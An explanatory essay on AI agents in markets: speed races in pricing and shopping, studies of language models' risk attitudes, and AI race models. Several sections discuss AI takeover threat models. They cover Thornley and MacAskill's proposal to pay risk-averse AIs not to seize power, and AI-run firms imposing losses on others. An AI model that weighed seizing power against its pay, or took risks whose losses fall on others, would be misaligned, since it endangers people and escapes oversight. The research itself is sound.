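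A difference in speed between sellers can raise all their prices. Suppose two sellers have no costs, and each sells 100 units, minus two for every dollar of its own price, plus one for every dollar of its rival's. If they set prices at the same time, each charges $33.33 and earns $2,222.

Now suppose one seller can reprice instantly, while the other must keep its price for a week. The slow seller knows that its rival will respond to any price cut with a cut of its own, so it has less to gain from cutting and charges $35.71. The fast seller charges $33.93. The fast seller's profit rises by 3.6 percent and the slow seller's by 0.4 percent, while customers of both pay more.

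Brown and MacKay estimate that this kind of pricing technology raises the five retailers' average prices by 5 percent and their profits by 10 percent, compared with a market in which all five set prices at the same time. Customers' benefit from buying the medicines falls by 4 percent. These figures come from a model fitted to one product category. With only five retailers, other differences between them could explain some of the price gap.

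Small sellers can also buy this kind of speed. In 2021, the software company Repricer.com charged $249 a month to respond to rivals' prices within 90 seconds and $79 a month for hourly repricing, according to a letter from MacKay and Brown to the UK's competition authority.

Fast repricing without judgement can produce absurd prices. Brown and MacKay describe two booksellers on Amazon whose software automatically priced the same book. One charged 0.9983 times its rival's price, and the other charged about 1.27 times the first one's. Each round of repricing raised both prices by about 27 percent, until the book cost nearly $24 million.

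### AI agents that take the first offer

Speed may matter more when customers also leave their shopping to AI. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Microsoft, simulated a market in which AI assistants shopped for customers and AI service agents represented Mexican restaurants or contractors. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two features, such as outdoor seating. The assistant searched for businesses, messaged them, received priced offers and paid for one.

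The researchers told the assistants to find a business that met every requirement at the lowest price. A purchase that missed any requirement counted as worthless to the customer. The larger version of the market had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

Bansal and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5. They also tested smaller open models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b and two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Assistants using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers when they started with the three businesses that best matched a request.

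The assistants did worse when they had to search for businesses themselves. Showing them 100 search results instead of three also reduced customers' total gains, by 65 percent with Sonnet 4 and by 44 percent with GPT-5, which the researchers had set to do little reasoning. With GPT-4o, the drop was only 4 percent. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the assistants contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted poor offers that arrived early.

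Across the models, assistants chose the first offer they received 60 to 100 percent of the time and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for response speed over quality. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some conditions. The preference was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors. It chose the first offer 60 percent of the time and the third 13.3 percent, a 4.5-fold difference. The order in which offers arrived mattered much more than position in the search results, where GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed almost no preference.

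The 10- to 30-fold figure overstates the business case for speed. If assistants chose at random among three offers, each business would win a third of the time. Compared with that, always being first would multiply a business's sales by 1.8 to 3. The figures also compare offers only by order of arrival, so they don't show how much worse the first offer could be before an assistant rejected it.

An assistant that pays for the first acceptable offer creates the same kind of race as a stock exchange. A business could win the sale by replying a millisecond before a rival with an equally good offer.

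### Newer models and real marketplaces

Studies from 2026 test related habits in AI agents, but not the same race between arriving offers. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices between New York hotels, with all the options shown at once. Five of the weaker models picked the first hotel listed 88 to 100 percent of the time. The other 23, including GPT-5.4, chose more on the basis of the hotels themselves, although some still favoured one position. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), a study of how marketing influences AI shoppers, also reports a strong bias towards whatever comes first. A model that compares hotels well side by side might still buy too soon when offers arrive one by one.

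AI sellers can be just as hasty. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which models negotiated with several buyers, with a limit on the total number of messages. Leading models tended to fixate on early high bids instead of finding out which buyer could pay most. The researchers then trained a model by rewarding it for the profit on each deal. It learned to approach more buyers before settling on one, and made substantially more money than the leading models. This suggests that training can correct a bias towards early offers, at least when developers can measure the result.

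Some models already wait before trading. In the simulated auctions of *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), agents using a large Gemini model typically closed deals when the best buying and selling prices were still about 50 cents apart, while agents using a large GPT model nearly always waited until the gap had almost closed. The first offer still mattered because it influenced the opening offers on the other side of the market.

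In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real belongings for 69 of the company's employees and agreed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The software gave agents turns in random order, so replying faster brought no advantage, but having a better model did. In parallel trial runs, Anthropic gave some people its strongest model at the time, Opus 4.5, and others the much smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, against a median price of $12.

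The people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, and the others rated theirs at 4.05. The participants were volunteers from one company, and nobody was trying hard to exploit anyone else. But the result suggests that slowing a market down would not by itself protect people with less capable agents.

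### Speed that creates value and speed that moves it

One way to tell whether speed creates value is to imagine slowing everyone down by the same amount. If every parcel took a day longer to arrive, customers would lose a day's use of their goods. But if every trader in London reacted a millisecond later, the same firms would win the same races, and the companies whose shares they trade would be no worse off. In these races, speed only determines who gets the money, so the spending on it is largely waste.

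Computers created value when they replaced people on trading floors. Aquilina and colleagues credit electronic trading with clear reductions in the cost of buying and selling shares. But most of those reductions seem to have come by the mid-2000s, before firms competed over microseconds.

The gains from stock market races are tiny compared with the whole economy. World output was about $86 trillion in 2018, so the estimated $4.8 billion was less than 0.006 percent of it. Even if races in other financial markets made the total ten times as large, it would still be under 0.06 percent. Winning every stock market race for a year would roughly double a $5 billion fortune but add only about half a percentage point to the growth rate of a $1 trillion one.

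Slower price competition could cost people much more than stock market races do. If Brown and MacKay's 5 percent price increase applied to goods that make up a tenth of the economy, buyers would pay sellers an extra 0.5 percent of output, about 90 times the cost of those races. This is an illustration, since nobody knows whether the effect would be as large for cars or furniture as for allergy medicines.

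### What slow participants can do

Investors can avoid most of the cost of speed races by trading rarely. Someone with $100,000 in shares who sells and replaces all of them once a year trades $200,000. At half a basis point, the races cost them about $10. Doing this every trading day would cost about $2,500 a year. Aquilina and colleagues conclude that ordinary households need not worry about the races when they plan their savings.

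The cost is higher for slow traders who post offers for others to accept. In theory, a slow firm loses every race over an offer it has posted. In the London data, firms outside the top six posted 58 percent of the offers accepted in races but accepted only 20 percent of them.

A fast agent is useful where speed is easy to achieve, as in online pricing. It is less promising on a stock exchange, where a new entrant would have to beat six firms that already win most trading races by microseconds. An agent that is faster than a person but slower than these firms would gain nothing there.

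Shoppers can also tell an agent to collect offers until a deadline and then compare them, which works like a small batch auction. A platform could do this for everyone by holding back all offers until the deadline. Platforms that assign work to AI agents could auction each task instead of giving it to the first agent that replies. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) studies auctions in which the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. In the worst case, these auctions lose about 37 percent of the value that the best assignment of tasks would create, but the loss is often much smaller in realistic simulations.

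Moving to a less public market can make a slow trader worse off. Dark pools are private trading venues that hide orders and often take their prices from public exchanges. If those prices arrive late, faster traders can profit from the difference between the outdated price and the current one. *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026) cites research which found that when dark pools traded at outdated prices, high-frequency traders were on the profitable side 96 to 99 percent of the time.

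## How much risk current AI systems accept

The earlier examples simply assume that AI owners take big risks. When economists offer gambles to today's language models, most appear cautious. But models differ widely, and the same model can appear cautious in one test and reckless in another. Nobody yet knows whether AI systems in general accept more risk than people.

### Five ways to ask a model about risk

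To measure how much risk AI systems accept, researchers mostly use questions that economists first wrote for people. The largest comparison, *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025), gave five tests to 50 language models and repeated each test 100 times per model.

Two of the tests ask for a stated attitude. The model either calls itself risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse, or rates its willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. The other three ask it to choose, though with imaginary money:

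- In the betting test, the model has $10 and can stake any part of it. It has a 33 percent chance of winning two and a half times the stake and a 67 percent chance of losing it, so each dollar staked gains 15.5 cents on average.
- In the menu test, it picks one of six coin flips, from a certain $28 to a flip that pays $2 or $70. The riskiest option pays no more on average than the one before it, so it should appeal only to someone who likes risk for its own sake.
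- In the investment test, it divides $100 between a share index fund and a Treasury bond. The fund has returned 9.08 percent a year with a volatility of 17.93 percent, and the bond 4.25 percent with very little volatility.

The average self-rating ranged from 0 for the Chinese model Baichuan2-7B-Chat to 8.11 for Zephyr-7B-Beta. Many models described themselves as risk-averse more than 70 percent of the time, while a few tended to describe themselves as risk-seeking. The ranking of models mostly held at higher stakes. In the investment test, a model's rank at the original stakes explained 95 percent of the variation in ranks at a hundred times the stakes, but in the betting test it explained only about half.

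Models' stated attitudes to risk only loosely predicted their choices. In the betting test, models that often called themselves risk-loving staked more, but those that called themselves risk-averse did not reliably stake less than neutral ones. In the menu and investment tests, only the risk-averse label made a clear difference. This mismatch isn't surprising, because a model can learn how an assistant usually describes itself from one kind of text and how investors divide their money from another.

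### Similar answers to very different bets

Ouyang and colleagues describe each model as having a stable "risk persona", but their figures for Mistral-7B-Instruct, an early model from the French company Mistral, leave room for doubt, even though they appear to show a consistent, moderately high tolerance for risk. The model rated its willingness to take risks at 6.28 out of 10, staked $5.65 of its $10 and gave the index fund 5.84 out of 10.

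The right stakes for the two bets, however, are very different. If the $10 were all the model's wealth, it would stake 62 cents under the Kelly rule. Staking 56.5 percent in every round would typically shrink a fortune by about 23 percent a round. In the investment test, a model following the Kelly rule would put all its money into the fund and borrow another 50 percent to buy more. Mistral's answers imply a risk aversion (γ) of about 0.12 in the first bet, which is close to indifference to risk, and about 2.6 in the investment test, which is ordinary human caution.

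The model may simply tend to pick numbers slightly above the middle of the scale. Or the betting test may be a poor guide because it ignores the player's other wealth. Someone with $50,000 in savings could sensibly stake the whole $10, since losing it would hardly matter. A language model has no savings, and the question doesn't specify any.

### Training for good behaviour makes models more cautious

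Developers train models to be harmless, helpful and honest, which is called alignment. Ouyang and colleagues tested whether this also changes how much risk models accept. They further trained Mistral, a model with few built-in restrictions, on 178 pairs of good and bad answers covering all three qualities. Its score on harmlessness questions rose from 56 to 100 percent, and it became much more cautious in every test.

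| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rating, 0 to 10 | 6.28 | 4.05 |
| Stake from $10 | $5.65 | $1.05 |
| Stake from $100 | $58.75 | $0 |
| Menu choice, 1 (safest) to 6 (riskiest) | 4.05 | 2 |
| Index fund, 0 to 10 | 5.84 | 3.49 |

The change in the last row would slow the growth of a fortune only slightly. If the bond is treated as riskless, the portfolio formula gives growth of 2.3 percentage points a year above the safe rate before the training and 1.5 points after it. With that 0.8-point gap, the bolder investor would need nearly 600 years to go from 1 percent of total wealth to half.

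The training arguably improved the model's choices in the betting test. Staking $1.05 out of $10 in every round would make a bettor's money grow very slowly, whereas the original stake would ruin the bettor.

Ouyang and colleagues repeated the training on four other models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama. Across all five, a 10 percent rise in the ethics score was associated with a 2 to 8 percent fall in risk-taking, depending on the test. But the sample was only five models, and Mistral had both the largest rise in ethics and one of the largest falls in risk-taking. GPT-4o, which already answered more than 90 percent of the ethics questions correctly, barely changed in ethics or risk-taking. Among models without the retraining, safety rankings explained only about 9 percent of the variation in risk rankings.

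Mistral trained on all three qualities staked nothing in the betting test whatever attitude to risk the researchers asked for, even when told to love it. The researchers conclude that alignment creates a lasting bias that users cannot easily override. But the version trained only to be harmless followed instructions well, staking $9.00 when told to love risk and 10 cents when told to avoid it. The full training may instead have damaged the small model, whose score on a separate sentiment-recognition test fell from 70 to 17 percent.

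A more practical test asked the models to use earnings-call transcripts from large US companies between 2015 and 2019 to predict whether each company would raise or cut its capital spending, on a scale from −1 to 1. The original Mistral averaged 0.124, the harmless version 0.050 and the fully trained version 0.001. Forecasts from the original and the honest version were significantly related to what companies later spent, but the fully trained version's were not. A company that relied on the fully trained model would have invested too little, mainly because the model's forecasts no longer separated good prospects from bad ones.

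### Gains, losses and newer models

The 50 models all date from January 2025 or earlier. More recently, Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, estimated the risk attitudes of twelve models from the internal scores that determine which answer a model gives. All twelve were risk-averse in a portfolio task, though to different degrees. This caution was less consistent than economic theory requires. The models avoided options that were worse in every respect, but their preferences shifted with the wording of the prompt, and their choice between any two options depended on what other options were present.

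People are also inconsistent about risk. When they have just received $1,000 and can either take another $500 or toss a coin for another $1,000, most take the $500. When they have received $2,000 and must either give up $500 or toss a coin to lose $1,000 or nothing, most toss the coin. Yet both choices are between ending up with a certain $1,500 and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. An investor with this habit gambles to escape losses, and so takes the greatest risks when they have the least money left.

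In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models 16 questions of this sort. Six were about preferences, like the one above, and ten were about beliefs, such as estimating a probability from evidence. More advanced models answered the preference questions more like people did and got more of the belief questions right. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four of the six preference questions, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku to three and the older Claude 2 to one. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten belief questions correctly, while its predecessor answered only two correctly.

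An investor with those two traits would forecast well and then bet on the forecasts as inconsistently as a person. But Bini and colleagues began the work in 2023, and models have changed since. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and a group of people matching risky choices. They separate reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, from conversational models, which answer directly. They report that reasoning models come close to rational choice. These models behave the same whether a question is framed as gains or losses, and whether they read the odds or have to infer them from past results. Conversational models' choices shift with both the framing and the way they learn the odds. Comparisons between related open models suggest that training in mathematics explains much of the difference between the two types.

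The leading models of late 2026 all reason, so they probably show less of the inconsistency that Bini and colleagues found. They could still be averse to risk, because an investor can be just as consistent with a γ of 10 as with a γ of 1.

### Choosing a model's attitude

A model's risk tolerance is more a choice people make than a trait of AI if developers or users can set it. Instructions alone have a limited effect. When Bini and colleagues told models to think like a rational investor who maximises expected utility, the models' answers became only modestly more rational. Adding useful information to the instruction did not help. In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Liu, Tang and colleagues asked models to match the risk attitude of an assigned person, such as a client with a particular background. The models did reasonably well in simple cases and worse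 in complicated ones.

Further training works better. Buchanan and Foster found that an owner can use it to set a model's attitude to risk. If this holds for the leading models, any advantage from risk tolerance will be available to whoever can afford to train or rent one. A cautious person could then have a model take investment risks that they wouldn't take themselves, provided they didn't override its decisions.

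### Risk in play, and the part that luck plays

A model has nothing at stake when it answers a hypothetical question, and its answer may only repeat something from the training data. In the St. Petersburg game, for example, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with every tails. The average prize is infinite, yet people will pay only a few dollars to play. A model could name a low price because it is risk-averse, or because textbooks on this famous puzzle report what people pay. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore gave 28 models altered versions of the game, with a limit on the number of tosses, repeated rounds or a different starting fortune. They stress that a model can give a cautious-looking answer without reasoning about risk as people do.

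Models can't rely on memorized answers as easily in games with opponents. Rong, Huang and Du (2026), in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, had leading models play no-limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker in which players can bet all their chips at any time. They recorded how often each model chose to enter a hand and how readily it raised the stakes early on. The models' styles ranged from conservative to aggressive and mostly stayed the same when the opponents changed. The models differed in how they adjusted when chips ran short or the pressure rose. But poker style is an imperfect measure of risk tolerance, because aggressive betting is sometimes the best way to win.

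Results from trading contests and simulated businesses are easy to misread, even though these tests seem more direct. If six models with no skill traded for a month, each with a yearly volatility of 80 percent, luck alone would put the best of them about 30 percent ahead on average and the worst about 30 percent behind. The best would look skilled and the worst reckless, although all six took the same risks. Even a skilled trader with an S of 0.4 would need about 25 years of results to show with reasonable confidence that the profits were not luck.

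The size of a model's bets is a better measure of its risk tolerance than its final balance. A model that loses money took too much risk if its bets were too large for its own forecasts, but showed poor judgement if the bets were a sensible size and the forecasts were consistently wrong. Poor judgement also explains the worse prices that the weaker model got in Anthropic's market for employees' belongings, where it bargained badly. Repeating the same simulation many times averages out luck, which is the main advantage of a simulated business over a real one.

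### A proposal to train AI to be cautious

In *Risk-Averse AIs*, Thornley and MacAskill (2026) propose that developers deliberately make AI systems risk-averse about money and other resources. They worry that an AI with goals its developers never intended might try to seize power because it has little to lose. Paying it to cooperate would give it something to lose, but the payment required depends on its attitude to risk. A risk-neutral AI with an even chance of taking over the universe would want more than half the universe, while a sufficiently risk-averse one would accept very little.

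They recommend constant absolute risk aversion, under which the sum put at risk does not rise with wealth. The value the AI places on wealth w is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where α sets the degree of caution. In their main example, α is 0.01 per dollar. Each additional $69 of wealth then halves the value of one more dollar.

This AI would take $40 for certain over a coin flip for $100, which it values at $38. It would still choose a 75 percent chance of $600 over a certain $5. But because u can never exceed 1, a coin flip for any prize, however large, is worth no more to it than a certain $69.

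Suppose the AI thinks it has a 50 percent chance of taking over, and a 51 percent chance that people will keep a promise to pay it for cooperating. It cooperates if

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.50,

where x is the payment. This requires about $394, which Thornley and MacAskill convert into a wage of roughly 10 cents a day. The method fails if the AI is more confident of taking over than of receiving its pay, so they intend it for systems that are not yet overwhelmingly powerful.

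An AI with a much higher α would be too cautious, and would rather steal $10 with 99 percent certainty than accept a 51 percent chance of $394. A much lower α can still work, but the same deal would cost more, about $3.9 million, or $1,000 a day, for an α of one millionth.

### What this kind of caution does to wealth

If a risky asset's extra average return is m and its volatility is σ, the fixed sum that such an AI invests in it is approximately

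m ÷ (ασ²).

With an extra return of 5 percent, a volatility of 20 percent and an α of 0.01, the AI would hold 0.05 ÷ (0.01 × 0.2²), or $125, in shares, whether it had a thousand dollars or a billion. Its γ, the measure of risk aversion used for other investors, equals α times its wealth, so it puts a smaller fraction of its wealth in shares as it gets richer.

| The AI's wealth | Share in the risky asset | Equivalent γ | Growth above the safe rate |
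|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 125% | 1 | 3.1 points |
| $1,000 | 12.5% | 10 | 0.6 points |
| $100,000 | 0.125% | 1,000 | 0.006 points |

With $100, it invests like a Kelly investor and even borrows. With $100,000, it earns almost nothing from taking risk.

Money in a safe account still compounds, so Thornley and MacAskill go too far in arguing that this reluctance to invest makes it all but impossible for such an AI to grow its wealth and gradually take over. Suppose people have a γ of 3 and spend 3 percent of their wealth a year, while the AI spends nothing. In the same market, people gain 1.7 points of growth from taking risk and lose 3 from spending, so the AI's wealth grows 1.3 points a year faster than theirs. If wages didn't top up people's savings, the AI would go from 1 percent of wealth to half in about 360 years. This slow gain comes entirely from the AI's patience.

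The number of AI systems also matters. Thornley and MacAskill recommend paying each running copy separately, because copies might not care about one another's money. At a minimum of 10 cents a day each, a hundred million copies would receive about $3.7 billion a year in total, a negligible part of world output. But they also suggest paying tens, hundreds or thousands of times the minimum, to allow for error and because AI systems might deserve it. At a thousand times the minimum, the copies would receive $3.7 trillion a year, or roughly 3 percent of world output, and they might save nearly all of it.

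The limit on risk also multiplies with the number of copies. At an α of 0.01, a hundred million copies, each managing its own money, would hold at most $12.5 billion in shares in total. At an α of one millionth, each could hold up to $1.25 million, and an AI with less than about $3 million would be at least as willing to take risks as a person with a γ of 3. An α of one millionth would therefore do little to limit risk-taking by a large population of moderately rich AI owners.

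### From small bets to enormous ones

Developers can afford to train AI on real gambles only when the sums are small. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether caution learned on small gambles carries over to gambles up to 98 orders of magnitude larger.

Most of the experiments used Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Before training, the model chose the cautious option in 2 percent of the astronomical gambles. Training on worked examples of cautious answers raised the rate to about 70 percent, whether or not some examples had exactly tied options. Training on pairs of better and worse answers raised it to 52 percent. Adjusting the model's internal activity while it ran, without retraining it, raised the rate to 39 percent. Other small models showed similar effects.

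Choosing cautiously 70 percent of the time is a large improvement, but it does not make the model dependable. If each choice were independent, the model would choose cautiously ten times in a row only about 3 percent of the time, and a single lapse could lose a fortune. Zhang and colleagues say that the result is not consistent enough for a reliable failsafe.

The starting rate of 2 percent seems to contradict the finding that language models are risk-averse. Part of the explanation is that the test requires extreme caution. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a question from the test's medium-stakes version. The AI has $70,000 and must choose between two gambles. The first offers an 86 percent chance of gaining $28,000 and a 14 percent chance of losing everything. The second offers a 78 percent chance of gaining $890,000 and a 22 percent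 chance of losing everything. The cautious answer, the first gamble, gives up an average of $664,000 to cut the risk of ruin by eight percentage points. A person could choose the second gamble and still be fairly cautious by ordinary standards. Models may also be more likely to calculate averages when a question states the odds, as these questions do.

Dhoot and colleagues tried to teach caution as part of a model's character. They wrote a short first-person description, with statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", and gave it to one copy of a model. They then trained a second copy, without the description, to respond as the first would in hundreds of everyday situations, none of which involved choosing between gambles with numerical odds.

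The method worked about as well as training directly on such menus, and on two Qwen models it carried over better to new kinds of question. When the researchers changed the test format, the Qwen models trained with the method made the cautious choice 90 and 95 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 percent for models trained on menus. On two of Google's Gemma models, training on menus did as well or better.

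Some of these failures would cost an investor money. When Dhoot and colleagues asked models to divide a budget freely instead of choosing from a menu, models trained on menus often put the whole budget into the gamble. After character training, the larger Gemma model was too cautious. It answered without calculating and turned down favourable bets in every question designed to check for excessive caution.

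Character training also made all four models more likely to prefer a smaller reward soon over a larger one later. The evidence is questionnaire answers, so this preference may not affect how an AI would handle money. If it did, the AI would save less. For AI systems that hold almost everything in safe assets, impatience would slow wealth growth more than further caution could.

### Cautious for itself, bold for an employer

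Competition might work against cautious AI. If a bank's cautious system turns down profitable investments, its clients can move to a rival whose system takes more risk, and developers will learn to sell bolder systems. Ouyang and colleagues raise a similar concern, that alignment could lead companies to invest too little.

Thornley and MacAskill reply that an AI that is cautious with its own money can still take large risks with an employer's. Most human traders at hedge funds, for example, are cautious with their own wealth, so their employers design bonuses that encourage them to take larger risks with the fund's money.

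Suppose an AI with an α of 0.01 receives a fixed fraction of a fund's profits and bears the same fraction of its losses. It wants $125 of its own money at risk, so it sets the fund's position at $125 divided by that fraction. If the fraction is one ten-millionth, the fund holds $1.25 billion in shares, which is exactly the Kelly position for a fund with $1 billion. The fund earns an average of $62.5 million a year from the extra risk, and the AI receives $6.25 of that.

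Thornley and MacAskill argue that an AI might manage a billion dollars for $6.25 a year, which no person would do, because the falling value of extra money describes how the AI chooses between gambles, not how hard it works. They think developers could train an AI to work equally hard whether it is rich or poor. Both this idea and the whole pay scheme for AI are plausible but untested. There is also little evidence yet that today's models respond to payment in the way the calculation assumes.

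If the scheme works, the worry about competition largely disappears for companies that own and direct their AI. Their wealth would grow as fast as their rivals', while the AI's own wealth would grow at little more than the safe rate. The companies' owners would gain from risky investments without losing their share of wealth to the AI that invests for them.

The protection is weaker when an AI controls a fortune it doesn't own. If the AI treats the fortune as its own, it will put only $125 of a billion-dollar fund into shares, and the owner will replace it. If it doesn't, its caution won't limit the fund's growth, and the fund may grow as fast as the pay scheme encourages. A very cautious AI could then end up running a rapidly growing fortune for an owner who never checks the accounts.

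The proposal also cannot restrain AI owners whose developers never adopted it, and these owners could outgrow the cautious ones. Employers can use the same pay schemes to encourage risks whose losses fall mainly on other people.

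## When the losses from risk fall on others

The investors described so far mostly bore the losses from their own risks. Someone who imposes a risk on other people leaves them part of the loss, and so can grow rich from ventures that destroy wealth overall.

Suppose a venture gains 100 or loses 200 with equal odds. On average it loses 50, so society is better off without it. But under limited liability, a company's owners can lose no more than they put in. An owner who put in 10 either gains 100 or loses 10, an average gain of 45. Other people bear the remaining loss of 190 half the time, which costs them 95 on average.

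The owner doesn't need a taste for risk to accept. Someone with total wealth of 100 who puts 10 into the company will end up with either 200 or 90. A Kelly investor would take that bet, and so would a cautious investor with a γ of 3. Without limited liability, both would refuse, because a loss of 200 would bankrupt them.

Lenders can protect themselves by charging more interest or refusing to lend, but a stranger injured by the company's product has no chance to do either. In the earlier examples, cautious investors fell behind bold ones but still became richer, whereas these victims become poorer in absolute terms as well as relative to others.

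### Owners with little to lose

A person who runs a reckless company can lose their career, their reputation and sometimes their freedom, but an AI system in the same position may have none of these to lose. No court can imprison it, and it may not care whether anyone shuts it down. Because the law doesn't let it own property, victims can't get compensation from it directly.

A company run by an AI may also have little money. If it pays out its profits every year, a later victim can claim only what is left. Delaware's proposed AI-run companies would have to keep a minimum amount of capital, but this protects victims only if the minimum is large compared with the harm the company could do. An owner could also divide a business among a hundred companies, so that victims of a disaster at one could not claim the assets of the other 99 unless a court treated them all as a single business.

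Paying AI systems, as Thornley and MacAskill propose, would give them something to lose. But a system that is cautious only about its own money would still have no reason to avoid a loss that falls entirely on others.

### Strategies that endanger everyone

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised an extreme version of this problem in a 2019 essay on the strategy-stealing assumption, the claim that people can copy any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence. Christiano argues that some profitable strategies risk damaging the world, and that some parties don't much mind that risk. Parties who do mind can't copy these strategies without accepting a danger they consider worse than falling behind, so the reckless parties gain ground as long as no disaster occurs.

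Suppose a reckless group starts with 1 percent of all wealth. Its strategy makes its wealth grow 20 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, but has a 1 percent chance each year of ruining the world. The world has a 79 percent chance of surviving for 23 years, at which point the group would hold half of all wealth. Everyone else could protect their share by adopting the same strategy, but if each new user added to the danger, the world would be less likely to survive.

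Christiano expected the effect to be small, and there are good reasons to agree. A global catastrophe would destroy most fortunes, so even a selfish party that wants wealth later has a reason to be careful. Most of the profitable gambles threaten a company or its customers, not the whole world. While reckless parties are still poor, everyone else has the resources to stop them.

The effect would be larger if a dangerous strategy were cheap and easy to hide, or if rival countries could not agree to ban it. It would also be larger if some AI systems could survive damage that people could not, because concern for their own safety would give those systems little reason to hold back.

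A party can gain from being reckless even if nobody takes the dangerous action. *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists*, an online discussion of Christiano's assumption, points out that only some parties can credibly threaten to destroy the world, or to risk destroying it. Suppose two parties must divide 100, the world is ruined if they fail to agree, and they choose the split that makes both gain equally from avoiding ruin. If both value ruin at zero, each gets 50. If one of them also cares about everyone else who would suffer, and so values ruin at −60, the same rule gives the reckless party 80 and the caring one 20.

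### Races to develop AI

Even parties who would mind a disaster may risk one to stay ahead of a rival. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

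A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The number e, for enmity, measures how much the team minds losing to a rival.

Suppose there are n teams, and none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the cut also adds danger in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance when

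s = μ ÷ (e × n),

and teams choose complete safety if this comes to 1 or more. The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 1, so that dropping every precaution can make up for the largest possible gap in capability.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
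| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The race is more dangerous when teams know about capabilities than when they know nothing. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to cut corners on safety. The most capable team wins in every case, so the teams run a large risk without changing the winner, much as traders who all buy the same faster connection gain no advantage over each other.

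Taking these risks leaves even the teams themselves worse off. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and no information, each team's average payoff is 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had chosen complete safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds an agreement to share the winner's windfall to this model. Sharing should reduce the danger in the same way as lower enmity, because the losing team is then less badly off.

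Models differ in who bears the setback. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers who ignore safety move faster but may lose everything they have gained, while their rivals lose nothing, so the harm from recklessness falls partly on the reckless developer. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a disaster ends both competing firms' profits, and each firm can change its speed as it watches the other.

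Fudenberg and Koh find that both firms race when risk is low and hold back when it is high, while at intermediate risk either outcome can last. But the risk needed to make them hold back can be very high. Suppose racing would raise both firms' profits by 20 percent a year, and keeping pace with safety research would raise them by 10 percent. If the risk from racing is constant, both firms do better by racing forever unless that risk exceeds about 10 percent a year. The firms accept so much risk because the model includes only their profits and leaves out everyone else's losses.

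Being behind also encourages risk-taking. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people who trailed in a simulated race were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Players also responded to what their opponent had just done, and attitudes to risk alone did not explain their choices. So a cautious company or country might become reckless if AI owners pulled ahead of it.

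*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three AI companies using illustrative numbers. If they race, they get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 4 percent. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the comparison illustrates the incentives rather than predicting how likely a catastrophe is.

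Each company in Gan's model bears only part of the danger it adds, which explains some of the extra risk. The prize for arriving first explains the rest, which is 65 percent on average, or 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75. Making companies pay for all the harm they cause would therefore still leave them with much of their incentive to race.

### What a lucky run proves

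Suppose a thousand companies each accept a 10 percent chance of ruin every year in return for 30 percent growth. If their risks are independent, about 350 are left after ten years, each almost 14 times as rich as when it started. The strategy would look safe to anyone who studied only these survivors.

If one disaster would ruin all thousand companies at once, there is a 35 percent chance that all of them survive ten years and a 65 percent chance that none do. If they survive, all their managers look skilled, and there are no failed rivals to suggest that they may only have been lucky. Ten years without a disaster is therefore weak evidence of safety.

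### Making the risk-taker pay

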